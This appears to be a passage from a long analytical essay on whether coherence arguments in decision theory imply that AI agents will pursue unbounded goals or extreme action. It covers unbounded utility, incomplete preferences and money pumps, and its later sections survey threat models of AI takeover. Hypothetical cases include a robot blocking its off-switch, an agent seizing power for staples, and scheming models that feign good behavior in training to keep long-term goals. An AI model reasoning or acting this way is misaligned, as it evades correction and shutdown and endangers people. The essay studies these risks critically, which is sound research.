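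Savage's seventh axiom is, roughly, that if one act is at least as good as every outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act itself. According to *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Savage's theory uses this axiom twice, first to show that utility is bounded and then to extend the expected-utility rule to infinite gambles.

Two tickets show the conflict with unbounded utility. Ticket A is the usual one, and ticket A⁺ is the same except that it pays 3 paperclips instead of 2 if the first toss is heads. An agent that values *n* ranks A above every prize A⁺ can pay, so by the seventh axiom A is at least as good as A⁺. But A⁺ pays more than A in one case and the same in all others, so by Savage's counterpart of independence A⁺ is strictly better. An agent with bounded utility avoids this conflict because it doesn't rank A above every prize.

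### Christiano's theorem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed in 2022 that the conflict doesn't depend on the details of Savage's system. His proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. It shows that no preferences over all gambles can meet three conditions:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
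- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome and an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent would give up any outcome in the series for an even chance of the next one or the baseline, and would give up the baseline for an even chance of the first outcome or the baseline.
- Dominance: if every part of a gamble is replaced with something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new gamble, even when there are infinitely many parts.

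For an agent that values *n*, let the baseline be no paperclips and the series be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The first few parts of a gamble G are as follows.

| Chance in G | Paperclips in G | Replacement the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | even chance of 0 or 27 |

Each replacement has a higher expected number of paperclips than the outcome it replaces. By dominance, the agent prefers the gamble made of all the replacements to G. That gamble yields 1 paperclip with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on, and nothing with the remaining probability of ½. But this gamble is G, so the agent prefers G to itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

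If outcomes can also be unboundedly bad, the problem also affects a weaker form of dominance, which requires only that a mixture of gambles that are all better than the status quo is better than the status quo (and likewise for worse). Suppose the agent has a ½ chance of gaining 1 paperclip, a ¼ chance of losing 3, a ⅛ chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. Pairing each gain with the next loss makes every pair negative, starting with ½ − ¾ = −¼, so the gamble is worse than the status quo. Setting the first gain aside and pairing each loss with the next gain makes every pair positive, starting with −¾ + 9/8 = ⅜, so the gamble is also better than the status quo.

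Christiano thought giving up unbounded utilities was the easiest solution. But he noted that these utilities describe what someone prefers, and it isn't clear that anyone gets to reject a preference because it causes problems.

### Defenses of unbounded utility

A drawback of giving up unbounded utility is that it can change an agent's ordinary choices. An agent that assigns utility *n* to *n* paperclips prefers an even chance of twenty or none to a sure nine, because the gamble's expected utility is 10. If it switched to *n*/(*n*+1), it would take the sure nine, which would be worth 0.9, against about 0.48 for the gamble. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects to changing an agent's values in finite cases to solve a technical problem with infinite ones.

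Several defenders of unbounded utility restrict the gambles that the axioms cover. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms that allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes without forcing utility to be bounded. Every gamble the axioms cover has a finite expected utility. For example, a ticket that pays *k* paperclips with probability 2^-*k* has no largest prize, but its expected value is 2, so an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips can rank it. The St. Petersburg ticket falls outside the theory because its expected utility for this agent would be infinite.

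Wakker reaches a similar result by keeping all of Savage's axioms except completeness, which he considers the most questionable. His agent needn't compare every possible act with every other. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* also relaxes completeness to remove the bound. But Christiano's proof doesn't use completeness, so the defense works only if the dominance condition also excludes gambles like G.

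In a forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, Richard Kennaway proposes a different revision of Savage's axioms. He compares the problem to finding the area under a curve. Mathematicians start with simple curves, extend the definition by taking limits, and accept that some curves have no area. Kennaway likewise starts with acts that have finitely many outcomes, then adds acts with infinitely many outcomes as limits. Every model of Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, but so do some agents with unbounded utility. The St. Petersburg ticket has infinite utility, and a version with every other prize turned into a loss has undefined utility.

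In Kennaway's system, a St. Petersburg ticket and an otherwise identical ticket that yields one more paperclip in every outcome have the same infinite utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better one. This also weakens the money pump, because the traveler is now indifferent between A and B plus 50 and may stay at home, though its preferences don't require it to.

But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that, under their extended theory of coherence, an agent can't be indifferent between all St. Petersburg gambles with the same odds. For example, let T be the number of paperclips an ordinary ticket will win, and toss a separate coin. One coupon pays 2 on heads and 2T on tails, and another pays 2T on heads and 2 on tails. Each coupon has exactly the same odds as T, but together they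 always pay 2T + 2. If values add up, at least one coupon must therefore be worth more than T.

Ord offers finer distinctions by using hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers that contains many different infinite values. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … gets the infinite value ω, so a ticket with doubled prizes is worth 2ω and a half chance of a ticket is worth ω/2. The improved ticket A⁺ is worth ω + ½. This solves the problem of comparing tickets, but ω is still greater than every prize, so the holder still wants to exchange any result for a new ticket. Russell and Isaacs had already argued that no exotic number could be the ticket's value. If some outcome were worth more than any finite number of paperclips, having it for certain would be better than holding a ticket that is sure to pay a finite number. (They don't object to infinite utilities as such, only to preferences that make gambles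 like this ticket possible.)

Resolute choice, or sticking to a plan made in advance, is another way to avoid the losses, and it would also have saved Sally from paying for the lock. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, a forum post, compares the ticket holder to Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveler who gets a lift only if the driver can tell that he will pay on reaching town. Once he arrives, he would rather not pay, but he does better overall if he is someone who will. Similarly, the ticket holder could resolve in advance to keep A whatever it wins. The post describes such commitments as messy and ad hoc, favors bounded utility, and leaves open whether they work in every case. Russell and Isaacs say that an agent which sticks to such a plan is no longer guided by decision theory, except in one very special decision. Precommitment also doesn't affect Christiano's theorem,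 because the theorem concerns preferences at a single moment, not a sequence of choices.

Finally, real agents may never face an infinite gamble. Kennaway argues that nobody could offer the St. Petersburg game, since covering every possible prize would take infinite resources. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* cites physical reasons to think that even the whole universe has only a finite-dimensional state space. A commenter on the precommitment post complained that Savage requires preferences over acts that are physically impossible. The usual reply is that the problem arises if an agent has any credence, however small, that such a gamble is real. Physics could be wrong, and by Cromwell's rule the agent shouldn't give that possibility zero probability. Kennaway thinks a theory of preference may exclude some games from its scope. One of his critics compares this to escaping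 an impossibility theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause the problem.

If only finite gambles matter, the argument against unbounded utility no longer works, but coherence still gives no reason to prefer it. Suppose the game stops after 1,000 tosses. The ticket is worth 1,000 to an agent that values *n*, so the agent will pay a fee of 100 to replace any prize up to 512 with a new ticket. Its prize is that small about 99.8 percent of the time. It keeps a prize of 1,024 or more. The agent strongly favors long shots, but it isn't certain to trade, so no one can guarantee that it loses.

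### Bounded goals that still reward more

If coherence favors either bounded or unbounded utility functions, it therefore favors bounded ones. This contradicts the argument that greater coherence would turn a limited goal into an unbounded one. An agent that values *n* might still not switch to a bounded function, because by the goal-preservation argument it has a reason to refuse unless it expects large enough losses from money pumps.

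Suppose the agent does change its goal, but wants to keep as much of the old one as it can. It could adopt *n*/(*n*+1), which ranks all sure amounts in the same order as *n* and passes every test that *n* fails. The St. Petersburg ticket with prizes of 2^*k* paperclips is now worth about 0.76 to the agent, while a sure four paperclips are worth 0.8, so it keeps any prize of four or more. Christiano's series also can't be built from a baseline of no paperclips. One paperclip is already worth ½, so an outcome more than twice as good would need a utility above 1, which no number of paperclips can reach.

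But *n*/(*n*+1) still rewards every further paperclip, so the new agent's goal is as open-ended as the old one. The function min(*n*, 9) passes the same tests and gives no reward for a tenth paperclip. Coherence doesn't favor either goal over the other.

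## Checking whether coherence arguments favor extreme action

An agent that maximizes the expected value of min(*n*, 9), where *n* is the number of paperclips, satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, even if it takes extreme actions such as building power stations to guard its cameras. Coherence arguments therefore give this agent no reason to become milder. They would support the worry about extreme action only if they gave milder agents a reason to become like this one, and whether they do depends on what makes those agents mild.

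### Restraint with and without a sure loss

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if there are at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise, minus 0.0001 for each hour of effort. It can work at a bench for one hour, which gives a 0.999 chance of nine paperclips, or spend 10,000 hours taking over a factory, which gives a 0.999999 chance. The bench plan has an expected utility of 0.999 − 0.0001 = 0.9989 and the factory plan has 0.999999 − 1 = −0.000001, so the agent works at the bench.

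This agent maximizes expected utility over outcomes that include the work done to reach them. The proof that such agents satisfy the axioms doesn't depend on what an outcome contains, so it also covers an agent that loses utility for every object it moves or person it inconveniences. Even an agent that values only saving effort, and so never does anything, is coherent.

Other kinds of restraint do violate an axiom. Suppose an agent ignores any difference in its chance of success smaller than 0.001. It sees no advantage in the factory, which adds only 0.000999. But it is also indifferent between chances of 0.9990 and 0.9984, and between 0.9984 and 0.9978, although it prefers 0.9990 to 0.9978. This violates transitivity. A trader could offer the two downward swaps, which the agent has no reason to refuse, and then charge a small fee to reverse both at once. The agent could satisfy the axioms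 either by attending to every gain, which might lead it to choose the factory, or by counting effort as a disadvantage, which would keep it at the bench.

An agent might instead follow an absolute rule, such as never accepting a higher chance of damaging other people's property, whatever it would gain. This violates continuity, but nobody has a money pump against agents that violate it. Bales doubts that advanced AI systems would necessarily satisfy continuity. His example is a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and will pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. An adversary might promise such a system an infinite benefit for £100, but the adversary could be lying, so the system would have to consider whether there was a better use for the money. A more practical drawback of absolute rules is that nearly every action carries some tiny chance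 of damage, so the agent may end up doing nothing.

### Agents that leave some options uncompared

An agent may also hold back because it has no settled preference between making paperclips and leaving a meadow alone. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between an untouched meadow with no paperclips and a factory on the meadow that makes nine would prefer a factory that makes ten. An agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference between the meadow and the ten-paperclip factory.

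The usual money pump against such an agent has two trades. Suppose it prefers nine paperclips to eight, and has no preference between either of these and the untouched meadow. It starts with a guarantee of nine paperclips, swaps this for the meadow, and then swaps the meadow for eight paperclips. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up with eight paperclips when it could have kept nine. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tests whether rational preferences must fit expected utility theory, using money pumps in which the agent knows the whole decision problem in advance.

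The agent with the meadow is permitted to make both trades, whereas an agent with circular preferences wants to make each of its trades. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses this difference to propose a policy for agents with incomplete preferences. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up nine paperclips for the meadow, it refuses to trade the meadow for eight. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it has no preference between the meadow and eight paperclips.

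Thornley's broader objection is to the common claim that certain theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that some other available strategy beats, unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He holds that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, establishes what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy its axioms, but not what happens if they don't. Some critics thought he was only disputing the term "coherence theorem". Thornley replied that the claim would be false however readers used the term. Critics also reasonably asked for a realistic example of a highly capable, economically useful system with incomplete preferences.

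Other philosophers think that agents with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps. Doody says so in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*. He also argues that any plausible decision theory that lets these agents follow what he calls the Never Worse Principle will make them violate transitivity. The principle forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose of predicting how an AI system will behave. He contrasts this with Thornley's question of whether such a system will actually decide by maximizing expected utility.

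Whether an agent must have complete preferences matters less for extreme action than it may seem. An agent with complete preferences has to decide how many paperclips the meadow is worth, but no axiom sets the number. It could value the meadow at a million paperclips and leave it alone.

| Why the agent stays at the bench | Axiom it violates | Is there a money pump against it? |
|---|---|---|
| It puts a price on effort or disturbance | none | no |
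| It accepts any plan above a threshold | independence | yes, though the case needs stronger premises if the agent is merely indifferent above the threshold |
| It ignores very small gains | transitivity | yes |
| It refuses any added chance of damage | continuity | no |
| It doesn't compare paperclips with the meadow | completeness | disputed |

### Any behavior maximizes something

The first row of the table relies on counting effort as part of an outcome. If outcomes can include anything, the axioms rule out very little. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how little with a simple construction. Take an agent's policy, which specifies an action for every possible history of what the agent has observed and done so far. Then define the utility of taking action *a* after history *h* as

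*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step by doing whatever it was going to do, and no other policy can earn more. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximizes expected utility, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A".

The construction must change if people can switch the agent off. Suppose operators will switch off the twitching robot after ten steps unless it blocks the switch at step three. Blocking the switch loses the point for that step but gains a point for every step after the tenth, so blocking scores higher under the original function. To match what the robot does, the function has to give 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy. This change separates two agents that are easy to confuse: a motor wired to twitch, which does nothing to protect itself, and an agent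 that values the number of twitches, which has a reason to guard its power supply.

Shah allows utilities to depend on whole histories of the world, whereas the paperclip agent's utility depends only on the count at the end of the day. When utility can depend on histories, an apparent loss is easy to explain as part of a history the agent prefers. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of the traveler, who only wanted to visit Paris for a while.

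The same freedom allows both a broomstick that floods the workshop and one that stops after two buckets. Shah concludes that the axioms are a "vacuous constraint" on behavior and that designers could in principle build intelligent systems that satisfy them without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. He doesn't claim that people will build such systems, and he treats how likely they are to build goal-directed ones as a separate question. He also expects that a system maximizing an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

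### The premise about outcomes

The worry about extreme action returns if we also assume that the agent cares mainly about how the world ends up, not how the agent got it there. If only the paperclip count at the end of the day matters, then effort, broken promises and seized factories matter only through their effect on the count. Nothing else in the agent's utility function then outweighs a tiny gain in certainty about reaching its goal, which is one of the conditions for a bounded maximizer to keep acting to raise that certainty.

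An agent that cares only about how the world ends up won't necessarily take extreme action, because it might care about the final state of the whole world, including the meadow and the people who live beside it. The prediction requires two assumptions: that the agent cares mainly about outcomes, and that the outcomes it cares about leave out most of what extreme action would damage. Neither follows from the axioms, so anyone who predicts extreme action from coherence needs to argue for both.

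### The case that capable agents care about outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, is the writer most closely associated with coherence arguments about AI. Bales names Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) as one inspiration for the argument he examines. Readers disagree about how much Yudkowsky meant to claim. Shah was answering the view that an intelligent system must be goal-directed because it must be coherent. On a more modest reading, expected-utility maximization is the right model of how an agent that already pursues goals would do so competently. This reading takes the premise about outcomes for granted.

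A 2021 written exchange between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, came closer to the premise. Yudkowsky described competent thinking as "navigating a path through time" to a destination, whether or not the thinker sees it that way. He said an agent will have money pumped out of it unless it gives the possible paths consistent weights, which determine how much it will spend on preparing for each. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honor. Yudkowsky suggested that an observer might be able to see honor as helping the agent reach some destination. Ngo pointed out that people don't usually regard their rules this way, and mentioned the instinct not to kill. Yudkowsky answered that people have poor insight into the structure of their own thinking.

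But an agent can value honor for its own sake and still be coherent. Someone who always refuses £10,000 to break a promise is not open to a money pump. Someone who refuses £10,000 on Monday and breaks an equally serious promise for £50 on Tuesday has done badly, because breaking only Monday's promise would have brought in £9,950 more for the same amount of dishonor. Coherence arguments apply to that inconsistency, but they don't imply that the person should value honor less.

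Ngo questioned how far the idea applies to real systems. He agreed that a high degree of consequentialism, or choosing actions by their consequences, would be very dangerous. But he thought powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world, and that other factors might matter more before AI becomes highly consequentialist. Yudkowsky replied that coherence is a simple pattern, and that simple patterns carry over to new situations even when the resemblance is weak.

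In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) accepted Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argued that it missed an important connection. Grace later defended a connection between coherence and goals that doesn't require certainty. She objects that Shah's reasoning concerns what is possible, whereas a forecast concerns what is likely. She adds that an observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits an agent's behavior even when the agent's real preferences conflict.

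In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 instead of $5 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor might replace it.

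Grace guesses that agents reformed in this way will resemble their earlier selves, with less internal conflict. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on a price of about twelve than develop an unrelated wish to ride a dolphin. The reformed agent will also pursue its aims more forcefully because it wastes less. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and after hundreds of thousands of years people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles. The pressure may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly argues that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness but may add to whatever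 goal-directedness an agent already has.

Her argument doesn't imply that a restrained agent would lose its restraint. Suppose an agent has two equally important tasks and dislikes effort. To raise its chance of success by 0.001, it will work up to one hour on the first task but up to five on the second. If the next 0.001 takes two hours on the first and four on the second, it does the work only on the second, though it could have gained as much on the first and saved two hours. To become coherent, the agent would settle on one rate for both tasks, perhaps between one and five hours. At any such rate, it would still refuse to spend 10,000 hours on a factory that adds less than 0.001. But if an agent gives no weight to effort or damage, becoming more coherent would help it build its power stations faster.

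*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) argues that a system able to finish hard tasks must keep turning back towards some target. A large engineering project will run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that switches to a new target at each one will not finish. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which means bringing about the same outcome from many starting points despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares warns that such a system could treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

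This is a good reason to expect that useful agents will have targets, including limited ones. A paperclip agent that gives up when its wire supplier closes isn't much use. But a persistent agent can care about things other than its target. A critical review of the post points out that a system could want both to complete a long task and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. Persistence also doesn't require an agent to pursue certainty without limit. An agent that deals with every obstacle likely to arise may succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and could then stop.

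Debate over Shah's post resumed in 2026, with more attention to how developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and the score usually depends on results. Critics argued that this training would eliminate agents that run in circles, including any that valued running in circles. Defenders replied that this could well be true, but that critics who rely on facts about training to supply the premise about outcomes concede that coherence alone doesn't provide it. One defender imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who care only about making the prices show funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took, and nobody would be making a mistake. The answer was that those players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded consistently.

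Competition of this kind can remove agents that waste a lot, but it does little to favor agents that pursue the tiny gains that lead a bounded maximizer to extremes. Over 10,000 training attempts, an agent with a 0.999 chance of success fails about ten times, and one with a 0.999999 chance will probably never fail, so training can reward the difference. Raising the chance to 0.9999999 would prevent about one failure in a million attempts, so 10,000 attempts would almost never reveal the improvement. An agent that put great effort into such a small gain would have to be extending a habit it had learned from pursuing larger gains.

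### How much pressure there is to avoid exploitation

Bales questions whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation. Company boards operate in fiercely competitive markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because the inconsistency does them little harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because their preferences are simpler and so easier to keep consistent.

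An exploitable preference does harm only when something exploits it. To exploit it deliberately, someone has to know about it and have the right goods to trade. People who have none of a rare mineral can't exploit a system's inconsistent preferences about it. Coherence also gives little protection against the usual ways of taking advantage of someone, which are fraud, threats and the use of better information. Developers who work on consistency could instead improve something else, such as the system's understanding of financial markets. No system could perform the computation needed to maximize expected utility exactly over a detailed picture of the world.

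A system may even have a reason not to make its successor coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor that ranked A above C would pay to exchange C for A, which its maker would consider a change for the worse.

Bales still thinks it's plausible that development will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they often encounter or where exploitation is a serious risk. But a system that only approximates a maximizer needn't pursue every small gain. If the paperclip agent with no penalty for effort stops at a 0.999 probability of success when it could reach 0.999999, it gives up less than a thousandth of the utility of success. That loss is far smaller than the losses a developer would notice, so the pressure to remove this restraint is weak.

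Because coherence alone predicts so little, Bales considers adding assumptions about the utility function. One is that advanced AI will have broad goals that aren't easily satisfied, such as one unit of utility for every chess game won, at any time and place. Such a system would probably seek resources and try to survive. But this argument doesn't cover limited, easily satisfied goals, such as making nine paperclips by six o'clock.

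| Change | Do coherence arguments push toward it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal content: from min(*n*, 9) to *n* | Neither way on the four axioms; against it if the axioms also cover infinite gambles | Both goals satisfy the four axioms, but unbounded utility conflicts with the stronger ones |
| Decision rule: from accepting anything above a threshold to maximizing | Toward it, with a strength that depends on how likely exploitation is | A threshold rule can violate independence, though the agent may have smaller repairs available |
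| Action under a fixed goal: from staying at the bench to seizing factories | Neither way | An agent can be coherent whether or not it values restraint; a push toward extremes needs the added premise that it cares mainly about a narrow outcome |

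## Checking for sources of open-ended goals other than coherence

An agent could have an open-ended goal for reasons unrelated to coherence. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, kaarelh observes that competent entities commonly resist attempts on their lives, try to become smarter and want resources. The commenter sees it as a very different question whether these entities' preferences ever come to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and thinks they may never do so.

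An agent with an open-ended goal may have started with a limited goal and lost it, which is goal-content drift. Or its goal may have been open-ended from the start, and nobody noticed because nobody had tested the part that can never be fully satisfied. Locking the goal against edits helps prevent drift, but if the goal was already open-ended, locking it only preserves the error.

### One insatiable preference among many

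*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a complicated agent will almost certainly want more. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen. Their wishes for wealth or a better world are harder to satisfy. By this argument, if even one of an AI's many preferences is insatiable, the AI as a whole is insatiable too, and it will prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on that preference.

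Suppose the paperclip agent also likes staples a little. With *n* paperclips and *m* staples, its utility is

*U* = min(*n*, 9) + 0.001 log(1 + *m*),

where log is the natural logarithm. Each paperclip up to the ninth adds 1. The first staple adds about 0.0007 and the thousandth about a millionth, but every staple adds something. Once its nine paperclips are secure, the agent will turn any leftover wire into staples, and it will go on for as long as it can get more wire at no cost. This would still be true if the weight on staples were a trillionth instead of a thousandth. Nor does it depend on utility being unbounded. If *m*/(1 + *m*) replaces the logarithm, *U* never exceeds 9.001, and the agent still wants every further staple.

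A penalty could still stop the agent, as one stopped the broomstick. If each staple also carried a clutter penalty of 0.00001, the agent would stop at 99.

The site adds that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard or impossible to satisfy fully. If an AI had fifty independent preferences, each with a 5 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. But preferences that come from the same training are probably not independent. If training taught the AI that every task ends, all fifty might be satiable.

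An observer who tests this agent only with paperclips will see it stop pursuing them after nine. When it later starts collecting wire for staples, its goal will seem to have changed, although its utility function hasn't. A better test is to give it nine secure paperclips and spare resources, and see how it uses the resources.

### Spare resources and risky seizures

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that adding options can't lower the best expected value an agent can attain, provided the old options remain available, keep their values and require nothing extra. The word "spare" matters because acquiring real resources takes time and may provoke a response. The agent has to take these drawbacks into account, and an insatiable preference may be too weak to outweigh them.

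Suppose the agent has nine paperclips and no staples, and is considering a seizure of power that would let it keep the paperclips and make 10^20 staples. If the attempt fails, it loses everything. The logarithm of 10^20 is about 46, so all those staples are worth 0.046 to the agent, less than a twentieth of a paperclip. It tries only if its chance of success *s* satisfies

*s* × 9.046 > 9,

which means a chance above about 99.5 percent. Other ways of valuing staples give very different answers.

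| Term added to min(*n*, 9) | Value of 10^20 staples | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × *m*/(1 + *m*) | 0.001 | above 99.99 percent |
| 0.001 log(1 + *m*) | 0.046 | above 99.5 percent |
| log(1 + *m*) | 46 | above 16 percent |
| 0.001 *m* | 10^17 | above 9 × 10^-17 |

All four agents are insatiable and would turn every bit of free wire into staples. We can infer almost nothing from this about the risks they would take. Those depend on how much weight each agent gives to staples and how quickly their value levels off, neither of which affects the argument about spare resources.

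It also depends on what the agent could lose. If a failed attempt would endanger the paperclips only 1 percent of the time, the second agent in the table needs only about a 66 percent chance of success. The companion site's argument is about superintelligence, which might face very little risk in taking what it wants, so a weaker agent's caution does not rebut that argument.

For such an AI, the question is whether it has any reason to leave people's resources alone. According to the companion site, sparing humanity would require the AI to forgo only a small amount of resources. In the staple example, if leaving the Earth alone reduced the number of staples the agent could ever make by a millionth, its utility would fall by about a billionth of a unit. Even a faint concern for people could outweigh that loss, if the agent had one and it covered the right things. The site compares our position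 to that of chimpanzees, whose habitat people destroy for land and timber even though many people care about chimpanzees. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that an agent might also have an aversion to seeking power. An aversion worth 0.05 would stop the second agent in the table from seizing power for 10^20 staples, even if success were certain. The mixed-preference argument doesn't show that agents will lack such aversions.

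The site also warns against taking too much comfort from satiable goals. An AI might be satisfied with one solar system and still start by using up the Earth. It might also regard people as a threat because they could build a rival.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page on the site, describes the reasoning about sums as a simplification of a deeper claim that planning that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little, avoids pushing too much, and never builds anything that pushes harder. People who say they have no great ambitions might still ask a reliable genie to wipe out malaria. The deeper claim is a prediction about what kind of planning survives as AI becomes more capable. It needs its own evidence, because it doesn't follow from adding an insatiable preference to a satiable one.

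### Goals learned from open-ended training

In February 2026, Jemal Young asked on LessWrong what concrete mechanisms could give AI models open-ended goals, and suggested three. Developers might train capable models on tasks with no natural end. They might also use an open-ended reward, such as a running total of points with no bonus for finishing and no penalty for taking longer. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, an AI learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Finally, training on a limited task might produce a model that internally pursues an open-ended objective and happens to do the limited task well.

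Young thought the last of these very unlikely, because the hidden objective would have to persist beyond the task, do better than simpler habits, and survive any training penalty for wasted computation. Young also ruled out two familiar suggestions. A subgoal such as getting resources gives an agent no reason to continue once the main goal is done, and present models seem to stop without trying to remove every doubt about success. One reply was that many training objectives, such as being helpful or maximizing the time users spend with a product, have no clear end point. Young answered that models trained to be helpful stop without difficulty, but accepted that maximizing engagement has no natural stopping point.

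Developers have commercial reasons to train for such measures. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also on the companion site, says a company won't want its AI to be lazy about maximizing user engagement. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that labs have already retrained models that acted a little lazy, and that a tendency to do useful work is hard to separate from a tendency to persevere. But an agent can persevere at a limited task.

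Other replies to Young suggested more direct ways for an AI to end up with open-ended goals. A model trained on human writing may absorb human ambitions, or play the part of a character who has them. People may also give an AI open-ended goals on purpose. Developers may build an AI that people can tell to go out and make the world much better, and someone who asks an AI to work out how to align its more powerful successors is also asking it to help decide what the future should be like.

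One respondent thought it very unnatural for a capable mind not to care about things broadly, because values extend to new situations. If you discovered that you lived in a computer simulation, you would care whether anyone switched off the computer, although neither evolution nor your upbringing had prepared you for the question. The respondent argued that a mind will usually have some reason to prefer one of any two options, and that it would be even stranger for it to find no option better than leaving things as they are.

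The simulation example is a good reason not to assume that an agent's concerns will stay within the situations in which it learned them. But an agent can have preferences in every new situation without always wanting more. An agent that wants exactly nine paperclips prefers ten to eleven and eleven to twelve, but once it has nine, no other number is better. For a mind with many concerns, the argument requires that at least one concern still gives it a reason to act further when the others are satisfied, which is the mixed-preference argument again.

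The length of training tasks may also affect whether models develop open-ended goals. In a later comment, Young quotes a June 2026 interview in which Rohin Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most. Shah's natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals. Young compares this with a July OpenAI post about models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", and asks whether training runs have become longer. The post describes how long models may act, but that doesn't show how long their training tasks last. If those tasks do become much longer, Shah's prediction will have less support.

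### Goals without a time limit

Even short tasks may produce goals that extend beyond them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how a model could come to care about what happens after an episode, the period whose consequences training directly rewards or punishes. One simple reason is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes to solve a math problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, without any condition that it stop caring after five minutes. Making it indifferent to later consequences takes extra work.

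Training also discourages open-ended goals. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, it gets a low score. Developers can also test for these goals deliberately. A model that has learned to collect gold coins may want coins in this episode or coins over all time. Both goals produce the same behavior until the model can give up coins now for more coins later. Developers can offer that trade and penalize the model for accepting it. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time may decline the trade so that developers don't change its goal.

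A goal with no time limit may still be satiable. For example, an agent that wants to solve a math problem needs only one solution, no matter how long that takes. But a goal of having nine paperclips at the end of every day, forever, would give an agent a reason to keep protecting them. The companion site gives a similar example of an AI that wants to defend one thing until the end of time, and so gathers matter to guard against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. That AI would be taking extreme action for a satiable goal, whereas wanting as many gold coins as possible over all time is open-ended.

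If the model learned the long-term goal from the start, it never had a limited goal to drift from, even if its developers intended one. Carlsmith also describes a way that training could turn a limited goal into a long-term one. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, which sometimes lowers its reward. If it cared about learning over a much longer period, it might behave well in training to survive and pursue that goal later. Training could therefore increase the model's reward by extending its time horizon.

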